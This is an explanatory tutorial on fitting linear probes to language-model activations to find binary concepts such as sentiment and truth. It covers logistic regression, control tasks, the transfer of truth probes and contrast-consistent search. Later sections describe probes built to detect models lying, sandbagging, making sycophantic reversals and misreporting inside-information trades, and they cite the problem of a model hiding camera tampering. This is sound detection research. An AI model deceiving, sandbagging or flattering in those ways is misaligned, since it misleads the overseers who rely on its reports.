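# Finding interpretable binary concepts in neural networks with learned readouts

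## What a concept readout is and why finding the right one is hard

A learned readout is a small function that takes the internal numbers of a neural network and outputs the answer to a yes-or-no question about the input, such as whether a piece of text is a favourable film review. Researchers usually call it a probe, and they fit it without changing the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) classes this as concept-based interpretability, in which a researcher starts with a concept the network might use and looks for something inside the network that matches it.

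The concepts are binary, meaning each input either has the property or lacks it. The intended concept is the one the researcher wants the readout to output. Fitting a readout is easy, but knowing which concept it outputs is much harder, because the network's internal numbers carry many properties of the input at once, and more than one may satisfy the rule the researcher used to fit the readout.

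### Activations and directions

A network processes its input x in layers. Each layer applies a learned function to the previous layer's output, so that a(1) = f1(x), a(2) = f2(a(1)), and so on up to the network's final answer. A layer's output for one input is a vector of numbers called the activation, written h. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an activation for every token at every layer, so a researcher must choose a layer and a token position before fitting a readout. In Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, each activation has 5,120 entries.

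The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a concept matches a direction in activation space, which need not line up with any single entry of the activation vector. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple version, in which the activation is a sum of vectors, h = c1 + c2 + … + cn, one for each concept in the input. In this version, rewriting a hostile review as a friendly one and changing nothing else moves the activation by the same vector, whatever else the review says.

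Film-review sentiment is one of the better-supported cases. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave small language models templated reviews containing either positive or negative words, and computed a sentiment direction by five methods. One method subtracts the average activation on negative reviews from the average on positive reviews, and another fits a readout. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had pairwise cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. None had a cosine similarity above 0.03 with a random direction.

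Some concepts have other shapes, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*). Such cases refute the strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are linear. The weak form, that some features are linear, is nearly impossible to refute because any counterexample can be dismissed as a feature the claim doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues therefore tie the claim to a specific model, layer, feature and dataset. The feature has a linear representation there if some affine map of the activation (a weighted sum plus a constant) predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance.

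A readout's accuracy can depend on exactly how the feature is defined. In a network trained on games of Othello, linear readouts that classified stones as "black" or "white" reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while those that classified them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99 percent on the same boards.

Some theoretical work also addresses why directions should appear. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) proved that, for a simplified model of text in which hidden binary concepts underlie every sentence, next-token prediction and gradient descent together favour linear representations. Lee and colleagues point out that proofs of this kind cover only the last layer, whereas experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. So far, the experiments give a better reason than the theory to expect a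 direction for sentiment.

### Three bits in one film review

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) gives a compact example. The experiment adds one of two sentences, chosen at random, to each IMDb film review, stating either that Alice thinks the review is positive or that she thinks it is negative. Each input then has two bits. Bit A is 1 when the review is positive, and bit B is 1 when Alice thinks it is positive. Their exclusive or, A XOR B, is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1, which happens when Alice is wrong.

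| Review | Alice says | A | B | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 | 0 (Alice is right) |
| positive | negative | 1 | 0 | 1 (Alice is wrong) |
| negative | positive | 0 | 1 | 1 (Alice is wrong) |
| positive | positive | 1 | 1 | 0 (Alice is right) |

All three columns have a plain meaning that a person could easily label. Requiring a readout to be interpretable is therefore not enough to find the right concept, because a researcher who wants A could still get A XOR B.

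Any two of A, B and A XOR B determine the third, so there is no logical reason to treat A and B as basic and A XOR B as derived. For example, if we start with "Alice says the review is positive" and "Alice is wrong", their XOR is whether the review is positive.

### The readout

The usual readout has the form

p = sigmoid(w·h + b).

The weight vector w has one weight for each entry of h, and w·h is the sum of the entries multiplied by their weights. Adding a constant, the bias b, gives the score z = w·h + b. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns this score into a number between 0 and 1, with a score of 0 giving 0.5. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used this form and answered "yes" whenever the output exceeded 0.5. When labels exist, researchers commonly fit w and b by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty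 that grows with confidence in a wrong answer.

The decision boundary is the set of activations at which the output equals the threshold. It is a straight line when activations have two numbers, and a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the activation space when they have more. The weights set the boundary's tilt, and the bias shifts it. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't move the 0.5 boundary, but it pushes outputs towards 0 and 1 if the number is above 1, and towards 0.5 if it is below 1.

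Suppose activations have only two entries, a positive review adds (2, 0) to the activation, and a positive verdict from Alice adds (1, 2). Take w = (2, −1) and b = −2.

| A | B | Activation h | Score w·h + b | Output p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 2) | −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | (3, 2) | 2 | 0.88 |

At a threshold of 0.5, this readout gives A in all four cases. At 0.9, which requires a score of about 2.2, it would classify every review as negative.

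The sentiment direction in this example is (2, 0), but the weight vector w is (2, −1). The second weight cancels the effect of Alice's opinion, since w·(1, 2) = 0. With weights (2, 0) and bias −3, the readout would still classify all four cases correctly, but Alice's opinion would shift its outputs, which would be 0.05, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.95 in the order of the table.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalize the distinction in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A concept's direction is a displacement between activations, while w is a rule for measuring them, so the two change differently when the units change. If the first entry of every activation doubles, the first entry of the direction also doubles, but the first weight must halve to keep the output the same. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*,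 also separated measuring a concept from changing it by adding a vector. They warn that a fitted readout picks up correlations. For example, if French text were mostly about men, a readout for "French" could partly track "male".

No choice of w and b turns these two-number activations into A XOR B. The two activations for which Alice is right sum to (3, 2), and so do the two for which she is wrong, so any w and b give both pairs the same total score. But a correct XOR readout needs negative scores for one pair and positive scores for the other. A readout of this form can get at most three of the four cases right, for instance by answering "A or B".

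That protection disappears if the activation has a third entry equal to 1 when Alice is wrong, because w = (0, 0, 4) and b = −2 then give A XOR B exactly. Large networks can contain such directions. In experiments covered by the online discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, linear readouts recovered XORs of seemingly unrelated features from a language model. The result may not hold everywhere. One participant tried "the text is marked Alice" XOR "the Amazon review is positive" on another model and got at most 75 percent accuracy, no better than an "or" readout.

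### Independence, causes and identifiability

Two bits A and B are statistically independent when knowing one does not change the probability of the other, which means P(A = a, B = b) = P(A = a) × P(B = b) for all values a and b. If half the reviews are positive and a fair coin picks Alice's verdict, each row of the first table has probability 0.25, and A and B are independent. If Alice instead reads the reviews and judges nine in ten correctly, among both the positive and the negative ones, the case A = B = 1 has probability 0.45 instead of 0.25, so A and B are not independent.

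Conditional independence is the same requirement within each value of a third variable. Suppose Alice has seen the film but not the review, and half of all films are good. A good film gets a positive review with probability 0.8 and, separately, a positive verdict from Alice with probability 0.8. For a bad film, both probabilities are 0.2. Across all films, both bits are 1 with probability 0.34, more than the 0.25 that independence would give. But the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 among good films and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 among bad ones, so A and B are independent given the film's quality. Conditioning can also create dependence. In the example where Alice flips a coin, A and B are independent, but given that she is wrong, A determines B.

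In a causal graph, variables are points and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use the standard term "parents" for the variables with arrows into a given variable. For the Alice who reads the review, the graph has an arrow from A to B. For the Alice who has only seen the film, it has arrows from film quality to both A and B, and none between them. For the coin-flip Alice, A and B are unconnected, though both still have arrows to "Alice is wrong".

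An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. In the case where Alice reads the reviews, seeing B = 1 raises the probability of a positive review from 0.5 to 0.9. If a researcher edits every prompt so that Alice says "positive", the probability stays at 0.5, because changing her verdict doesn't change the review. Researchers can also intervene inside a network by replacing an activation with another vector, running the later layers, and comparing the outputs. In steering, which is one such intervention, they move the activation along a chosen direction.

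A concept is identifiable when the data and the assumptions determine it uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the readouts or swapping 0 and 1. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "equivalence class" for the set of hypotheses that we can't distinguish with the available evidence. In the paper's example, sentiment and topic always change together in a dataset, so no method can recover either one separately.

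Alice's answers can cause the same problem. If she is right about every review, A and B always have the same value. If she always says "positive", she is wrong exactly when the review is negative, so the XOR readout looks like a harmless swap of A's two values until she first says "negative".

### What the objective leaves open

Training searches for a readout that scores well on an objective. If the score depends only on some property, readouts of all concepts with that property score equally well. For example, an objective might reward a readout for answering confidently and for answering "yes" to half of the inputs. On the coin-flip data, A, B and A XOR B all satisfy this objective perfectly. If A is the intended concept, readouts of the other two are unintended readouts, but the objective does not penalise them. Farquhar and colleagues note that which one training finds then depends on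 factors such as the prompt, the optimisation algorithm and the choice of model.

Researchers have proposed four ways to single out the intended concept. One is to supply labelled examples, here reviews that people have marked positive or negative. Another uses logical relations, such as the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. A third requires a set of readouts to be statistically independent of one another, assuming that the intended concepts vary independently in the data. The fourth identifies a concept by what causes it and what changes when someone intervenes on it.

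The choice among the four matters more when nobody can supply the labels than it does for film reviews, where labels are easy to get. Burns and colleagues wanted to find out what a language model treats as true, including when its output is false and human raters cannot tell. Farquhar and colleagues observe that people have no ground truth for what a model knows, only for what they think they know themselves. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a problem statement from the research group ARC, describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras will show. Some plans would tamper with the cameras, and the model's internal state might reflect the tampering even though the predicted pictures look fine.

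The three bits carry over to this setting. Let A be "the statement is true according to the model" and B be "a human evaluator will judge it true", so that A XOR B marks the cases where the evaluator is mistaken according to the model. If training includes only questions that both the evaluator and the model get right, A and B never differ. Friedl and colleagues proved that feedback on a system's behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest system, even when all the feedback in training is correct, because training may instead produce a system that simulates the evaluator. A readout works on activations, not behaviour, so the theorem does not rule out this approach. But the activations may encode both A and B, and a researcher without labels still needs a reason to prefer one over the other.

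## The case for defining a concept by labelled examples

The most direct way to specify a concept is to supply labelled examples. Someone marks a few thousand film reviews as positive or negative, and training searches for weights that reproduce these labels. When a coin flip decides Alice's verdict on each review, a readout of "Alice says it is positive" matches the labels only half the time, and so does a readout of "Alice is wrong". The labels therefore distinguish both concepts from the review's sentiment, while an objective that rewards only confident and balanced answers scores all three equally. The labels also determine which answer counts as "yes".

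Labels also let a researcher choose the concept in advance. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, contrast this with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large set. A sparse autoencoder yields detectors for many concepts, but nobody can choose those concepts beforehand, and each new model needs its own expensive autoencoder. A labelled dataset can be reused on any model.

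Supervised readouts perform very well when the test inputs resemble the training inputs. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate probe to each of ten datasets of honest and deceptive responses, and nine of the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on their own dataset. The AUROC is the probability that a readout gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

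The weakness of labelled examples is that they fix the answers only on the labelled inputs. Two readouts can agree on all of those inputs and disagree on all others, so the resulting concept depends heavily on which one the fitting procedure produces.

### Fitting a readout to labels

The researcher runs every labelled text through the network and stores one activation per text, taken from a chosen layer and token position. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, that was layer 12. The best layer varies with the concept. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found that probe scores in Google's Gemma-2-2B rose most steeply at layer 14 for truthfulness and at layer 22 for toxicity.

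The token position can determine what a probe learns. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, swapped activations between a true and a false prompt and found that activations at the end of a statement strongly affected whether the model called it true, so they fitted their probes at the closing punctuation mark. Natarajan's group wanted to detect an intention to deceive, so they left out the last five tokens of each response, where the probe could have detected whether the stated fact was true instead.

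Many researchers then rescale each entry of the activation to mean 0 and variance 1, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does. With labels y equal to 1 or 0 and outputs p = sigmoid(w·h + b), training minimises

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The sum is the cross-entropy over N examples. For a positive review, the loss is 0.01 if the output is 0.99 and 4.6 if the output is 0.01. The last term is the weight penalty, which grows with the squared length of w. If some boundary separates the two classes perfectly, the weights would grow without limit if there were no penalty, because larger weights make correct answers more confident. The penalty also gives L exactly one minimum when the data contain both classes, so the result doesn't depend on where training starts.

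Training moves the weights against the gradient, the list of slopes of L with respect to each weight. For one example, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to p is (p − y)/(p(1 − p)) and the slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so their product is p − y. Since the score is w·h + b, the gradient is (p − y)h for the weights and p − y for the bias. The penalty adds λw to the weight gradient. So if the output for a positive review is too low, the weights move in the direction of that review's activation, by an amount proportional to the error.

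Take the four two-number activations from the earlier example, label them by A, and start from w = (0, 0) and b = 0.

| A | B | Activation h | Output p | p − y | (p − y)h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | (2, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 | (−1, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | (3, 2) | 0.5 | −0.5 | (−1.5, −1) |

The last column averages to (−0.5, 0), and the errors average to 0. A step of size 1 against the gradient gives w = (0.5, 0) and b = 0, which lowers the cross-entropy from 0.69 to 0.55. The penalty contributes nothing to this step because the weights start at zero. A second step, ignoring the penalty, gives w = (0.62, −0.22) and b = −0.17. The second weight is now negative, so the readout is starting to cancel the effect of Alice's opinion.

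Finally, the researcher measures accuracy on examples that were not used for fitting. Abdelwahab's group used 70 percent of their examples for training, 10 percent for validation and 20 percent for the final test.

### Logistic regression and the difference of means

Fitting w and b this way is logistic regression. A simpler method sets w to the difference between the two classes' average activations. It is one of the five methods Tigges and colleagues used for sentiment. In the example, the averages are (0.5, 1) and (2.5, 1), so the difference is (2, 0), which is exactly the sentiment direction. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) turns such a direction into a classifier by keeping w and fitting only b.

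With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the first gradient step of logistic regression from zero weights always points along the difference of means, as it did above. With further training and no penalty on the weights, logistic regression on separable data approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. For these four activations, the weights of that boundary are proportional to (2, −1). A very heavy penalty keeps the weights close to zero and their direction close to the difference of means.

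Marks and Tegmark regard the tilt as a defect if the aim is to find the concept's direction. When a second feature's direction isn't perpendicular to the concept's, logistic regression turns w away from the concept's direction to avoid interference. The tilt is useful for classification, and they show how to add it to the difference of means by multiplying by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary within each class. This method is called linear discriminant analysis. The covariance matrix of the four activations here has no inverse, because the activations within each class lie on a line. Adding a little random noise to each entry of the activations makes the matrix invertible, and the correction then turns the difference of means, (2, 0), into very nearly a multiple of (2, −1).

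Logistic regression and the difference of means classify about equally well. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared them on medical questions in four models and found average AUROCs of 0.721 for logistic regression and 0.724 for the difference of means, which had a larger advantage on one unfamiliar style of writing. The directions they find differ more in their effect on a model. Marks and Tegmark computed both directions from the same statements about cities and their negations, then added each one to the activations of false statements in LLaMA-2-13B. The difference of means moved the model 85 percent of the way to treating the false statements as true, while the logistic regression direction moved it 33 percent.

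### Control tasks

A linear readout with 5,120 weights, as for LLaMA-2-13B, can fit any labelling of up to 5,121 examples, even random labels, barring unlucky alignments among the activations. Testing on held-out examples catches most of this overfitting, but the held-out text may contain the same words as the training text. A probe can then memorise the label for each word and appear to have found something in the network.

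Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They trained probes on representations from ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed on new text only by recognising words and remembering their tags. They defined "selectivity" as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

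A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 percent on the real task and 92.8 percent on the control, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher linear-probe accuracy than its second, but the second was 5.4 points more selective, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first.

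Hewitt and Liang needed a control task that only memorisation could solve. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to that property, on the grounds that such a task hardly resembles language. A more practical problem is that control tasks are hard to apply to yes-or-no concepts about whole texts, which rarely recur word for word. Abdelwahab's group trained probes on texts with shuffled labels and tested them on the true labels, where accuracy fell to about 50 percent. Shuffled labels hold no information about the true ones, so any probe would score about 50 percent on this test, however good it was at memorising.

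Two other checks are more convincing. Abdelwahab and colleagues also compressed the activations, and a probe for ambition at the last layer of Llama-3-8B still reached 88 percent accuracy with 80 weights, compared with 92 percent with all 4,096. When Bao and colleagues replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones, the AUROC of their truth probes dropped from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so training the probes could not have produced the distinction by itself.

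### Correlates of the label

A probe can pass all of these checks and still read the wrong concept if that concept is present in the activations and agrees with most of the labels. Suppose again that Alice reads the reviews and judges nine in ten correctly. The average activation is then (2.9, 1.8) for positive reviews and (0.1, 0.2) for negative ones, so the difference of means is (2.8, 1.6). The natural threshold is 5.8, the score halfway between the two averages.

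| A | B | Activation h | Score with w = (2.8, 1.6) | Above 5.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | (2, 0) | 5.6 | no |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 2) | 6.0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | (3, 2) | 11.6 | yes |

This readout outputs B in every case. It matches 90 percent of the labels, even though a human correctly labelled every review for A. Logistic regression with a light penalty would do better, because it can use the 10 percent of reviews on which Alice is wrong to find weights near (2, −1).

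Correlates like this are common in real data. In statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the statement. Adding "not" changes the correlation to −0.63, because "France" is still the most likely ending for "The city of Paris is not in". To test how well probability could substitute for truth, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on likely and unlikely text that stated no facts. These probes classified Spanish vocabulary statements accurately but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. Training truth probes on statements together with their negations improved their accuracy on other datasets, because the added examples break the correlation between truth and probability.

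Removing a concept's correlates from the training data also helped with lie detectors in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). Most earlier probes reached AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94 on replies from models playing characters who deny facts. Some probes that had done well fell below chance on data where true replies tended to be less probable and less compliant with the user's instructions. A probe trained on data that removed truth's correlations with both probability and compliance scored 0.98 on the characters' own replies.

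Even a probe that transfers well to a new topic may not have learned the intended concept. *Rift* (2026) reports that a lie probe for a small Qwen model, trained on one of three subjects (geography, science or history) and tested on another, had an AUROC of 1.000 for all six train-test pairs. It also warns that the lies in all three subjects followed a common template, which the probe may have learned instead.

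### Do truth probes transfer between tasks?

If the labels for one task were enough to pick out truth, a probe trained on trivia should also work on arithmetic. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* with Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They used seven tasks covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Each model answered the questions, another language model marked the answers right or wrong, and they trained a logistic regression probe to predict the marks.

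Probes mostly failed badly on tasks they weren't trained on. They transferred well between the three sets of factual questions but poorly to and from biology and mathematics. The cosine similarity between two probes' weight vectors was mostly below 0.5, though it exceeded 0.7 for two sets of trivia questions. When probes were trained with a penalty that drives most weights to zero, most pairs shared less than 15 percent of the activation entries they used. Training on six tasks didn't produce a good probe for the seventh, and neither did a weighted sum of the six separate probes or a more complex probe with 16 expert networks.

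However, calling the probes "orthogonal" overstates how different their directions are. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of around 0.02. The similarity between two probes also explained only 35 percent of the variation in how well they transferred, so the transfer failures are stronger evidence than the geometry.

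Bao and colleagues, also in 2025, reached a more hopeful conclusion using probes trained on short factual statements from six topics. They tested Llama models of increasing capability by training probes on affirmative statements and using them to classify negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four for Llama-3.1-8B and on all six for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. Probes for Llama-3.1-8B also transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", multiple-choice exams, trivia questions and questions about a supplied passage. On the exams, they generally beat probes trained on the exam questions.

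Part of the disagreement comes from how the two groups set up their tests.

| | Azizian and colleagues | Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the training labels mark | whether the model's own answer is correct | whether a short written statement is true |
| Layers | the last, and one three quarters of the way up | 12 or 13 in smaller models, 33 in the largest |
| Standard of comparison | a probe trained on the test task | an AUROC of 0.5 |

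An AUROC just above 0.5 counts as successful transfer in one study and as a serious failure in the other. A modest success can have little practical value. Bao's group sampled trivia answers from Llama-3.1-8B and kept only those the probe classified as true. This raised accuracy from 55.3 to 64.1 percent, but those figures imply that the probe also classified almost two thirds of the wrong answers as true. Azizian's group attributed transfer to similarity between the tasks, whereas Bao's group attributed it to the capability of the model. Neither group found that more complex probes were reliably better than linear ones.

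Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and task-specific truth directions coexist in the same model. Their probes for Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. But the probes did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to a science question after a user with an impressive biography states a different one. The user plays the same role here as Alice. A probe trained on all the datasets together performed well on every one, including the sycophantic lies.

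They also explain why cosine similarity predicts transfer so poorly. Activations vary mainly along fewer than 100 of the model's 8,192 dimensions, and weights on the others hardly affect the scores. The weight vectors (1, 5) and (1, −5), for instance, have a cosine of −0.92, but if the second entry of the activation never changes, they rank all inputs identically. Ying's group therefore used

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv)),

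where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, so that each direction counts according to how much the data vary along it. This measure accounted for 98 percent of the variation in transfer, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine.

The success of joint training is weaker evidence for a single concept of truth than it looks, because a readout with thousands of weights can add up several task-specific directions. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be such a sum. Azizian's group found that a probe trained on all seven tasks was only slightly worse than seven separate probes, and that adding up the separate probes' weight vectors worked about as well. One readout can thus serve every labelled task, but this gives little assurance that it will work on a task without labels.

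### Better datasets and narrower probes

One response is to build datasets whose positive and negative examples differ as little as possible except in the concept. Abdelwahab and colleagues took 30,000 short passages from Project Gutenberg books as templates. For each template, a language model wrote one passage with the concept and one without, both imitating the template's structure. One pair for ambition contrasts "I aim to reach a million followers this year" with "I need the followers to see this". The researchers then relabelled every passage using a second prompt, which had already matched human labels at least 90 percent of the time on 360 or more examples, and kept only pairs with opposite labels.

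This produced between 8,296 and 15,350 examples for each of four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. Probes on seven models detected all four well above chance, with accuracy of around 90 percent for ambition in the middle layers. But a probe for ambition reached 87 percent on the average of the word vectors that enter Llama-3-8B, before any layer has processed them. The examples were matched in sentence structure but evidently still differed in vocabulary, so a probe could get most of its accuracy from words such as "aim" and "reach". In longer stories, probes on the last token followed the concept as it came and went, while probes on the running average did not. The last-token result is better evidence than the accuracy figures are that the network computes something about ambition beyond the choice of words.

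For deception, the contrast used to define the labels seems to matter more than any technical choice. Natarajan's group paired the same factual statements with prompts asking for either honesty or deceit, and trained probes to tell which prompt the model had received. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the prompt pair explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, the layer 2.7 percent, and the set of facts 2.5 percent.

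The usual prompts gave an average AUROC of 0.689 on ten deception datasets, and the resulting probe flagged harmless fiction. The best single alternative raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best prompts for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that choice used the test labels. In a fairer test on synthetic data, where the type of deception was known in advance, the probe matched to that type beat the usual one for 12 of 16 types. "Deception" may be too broad a label for one linear readout.

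Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, kept the labels but restricted the probe's inputs. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on deceptive role-play, then tested them on reports by a model that had traded on inside information, on its answers when asked to confirm the trade, and on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). They described each activation by its values along 100 principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the training activations vary most. A greedy search added one component at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved performance on labelled examples from the test task, but the probe's weights were still learned only from role-play.

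| AUROC | Trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play probe, full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play probe, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play probe, components chosen by greedy search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Probe trained on the test task, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

About 15 well-chosen components were enough to bring the role-play probe close to one trained on the test task. The role-play labels had been compatible with a good readout all along, but training on the full activation had found a different one. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily did not transfer well. (For the trade confirmations the original probe already scored 0.874, leaving little to improve.)

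The greedy search needs labels from the test task, so it shows only that a good subset of components exists. To find one without those labels, Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the training examples with the highest and lowest values on each component. The model described the contrast between them and rated how likely it was to hold in other settings. The 19 components that got the top rating in each of two runs closed 78 percent of the gap between the original probe and the greedy search on trading reports, but only 25 percent on sandbagging. These results come from one model and one source of training data, and they depend on a judgement about which contrasts are general as well as on labels.

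Labels cannot capture some distinctions, however good the labels are. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and note that such statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". Separating them would require correctly labelled statements that are true but that people reject, or false but that people accept. Human evaluators can supply these for errors that people used to make or that other people still make, but not for their own current errors.

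## The case for finding a concept by its logical relations

People often know how the correct labels must relate to one another even when they can't supply the labels themselves. A short list of these relations may be enough to identify a concept inside a network without any labelled examples.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues based the best-known method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS), on the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The researcher takes questions with two possible answers and pairs each question with both answers. For a film review, x+ is the review, a question about its sentiment and the answer "positive", and x− is the same text with the answer "negative". Exactly one text in each pair ends in the right answer. The activations at the last token of x+ and x− are h+ and h−. The readout's output p(x+) stands for the probability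 that "positive" is the right answer, and p(x−) for the probability that "negative" is.

The two activations come from texts that end in different words, regardless of which text is true. A readout that detected the word "positive" would output 1 for every x+ and 0 for every x−, which satisfies the rule about negations perfectly. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average h+ from each h+ and the average h− from each h−. If the word "positive" adds the same vector to every h+, that vector is also in the average, so the subtraction removes it. Information about truth remains as long as "positive" is the right answer for some reviews and the wrong one for others.

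Training then looks for the weights w and bias b that minimise the average over all pairs of

L = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min{p(x+), p(x−)}².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is zero when at least one of the two probabilities is 0.

| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
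|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The search needs both losses because a readout that always output 0.5 would have zero consistency loss, and one that gave every answer a probability of 0 would have zero confidence loss. Burns and colleagues ran the search from ten random starting points and kept the result with the lowest loss, which requires no labels.

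The method averages the readout's two estimates of the probability that the answer is "positive", p(x+) and 1 − p(x−). If p(x+) is 0.9 and p(x−) is 0.2, the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) points out that this average exceeds 0.5 exactly when w·(h+ − h−) is above zero. The bias cancels, so the classification depends only on the difference between the two activations.

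The last two rows of the table show that the loss doesn't determine which output means "true". A readout and its mirror image, with every p replaced by 1 − p, can both reach zero loss. For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate on the test set. That choice uses the test labels and guarantees a score of at least 50 percent. They also describe a way to choose without labels. If the readout puts two statements in opposite groups, one should be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. If the network can handle "and", the group in which the readout puts the joined statement is the "false" group.

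### How well it worked

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, which covered sentiment, topics, textual entailment, story completion, question answering and common sense. They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, in which the model is asked the question and the answer it assigns a higher probability is taken. They also adjusted the decision threshold for zero-shot prompting so that each answer was chosen half the time, which raised its average accuracy from 62.8 to 67.2 percent. The averages exclude T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

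| Accuracy (%) | Zero-shot, adjusted | CCS | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

Most of the average gain of 4 points comes from T5, and without that model the gain is less than 2 points. Using labels added another 12.5 points on average, so the activations contained much information that CCS missed.

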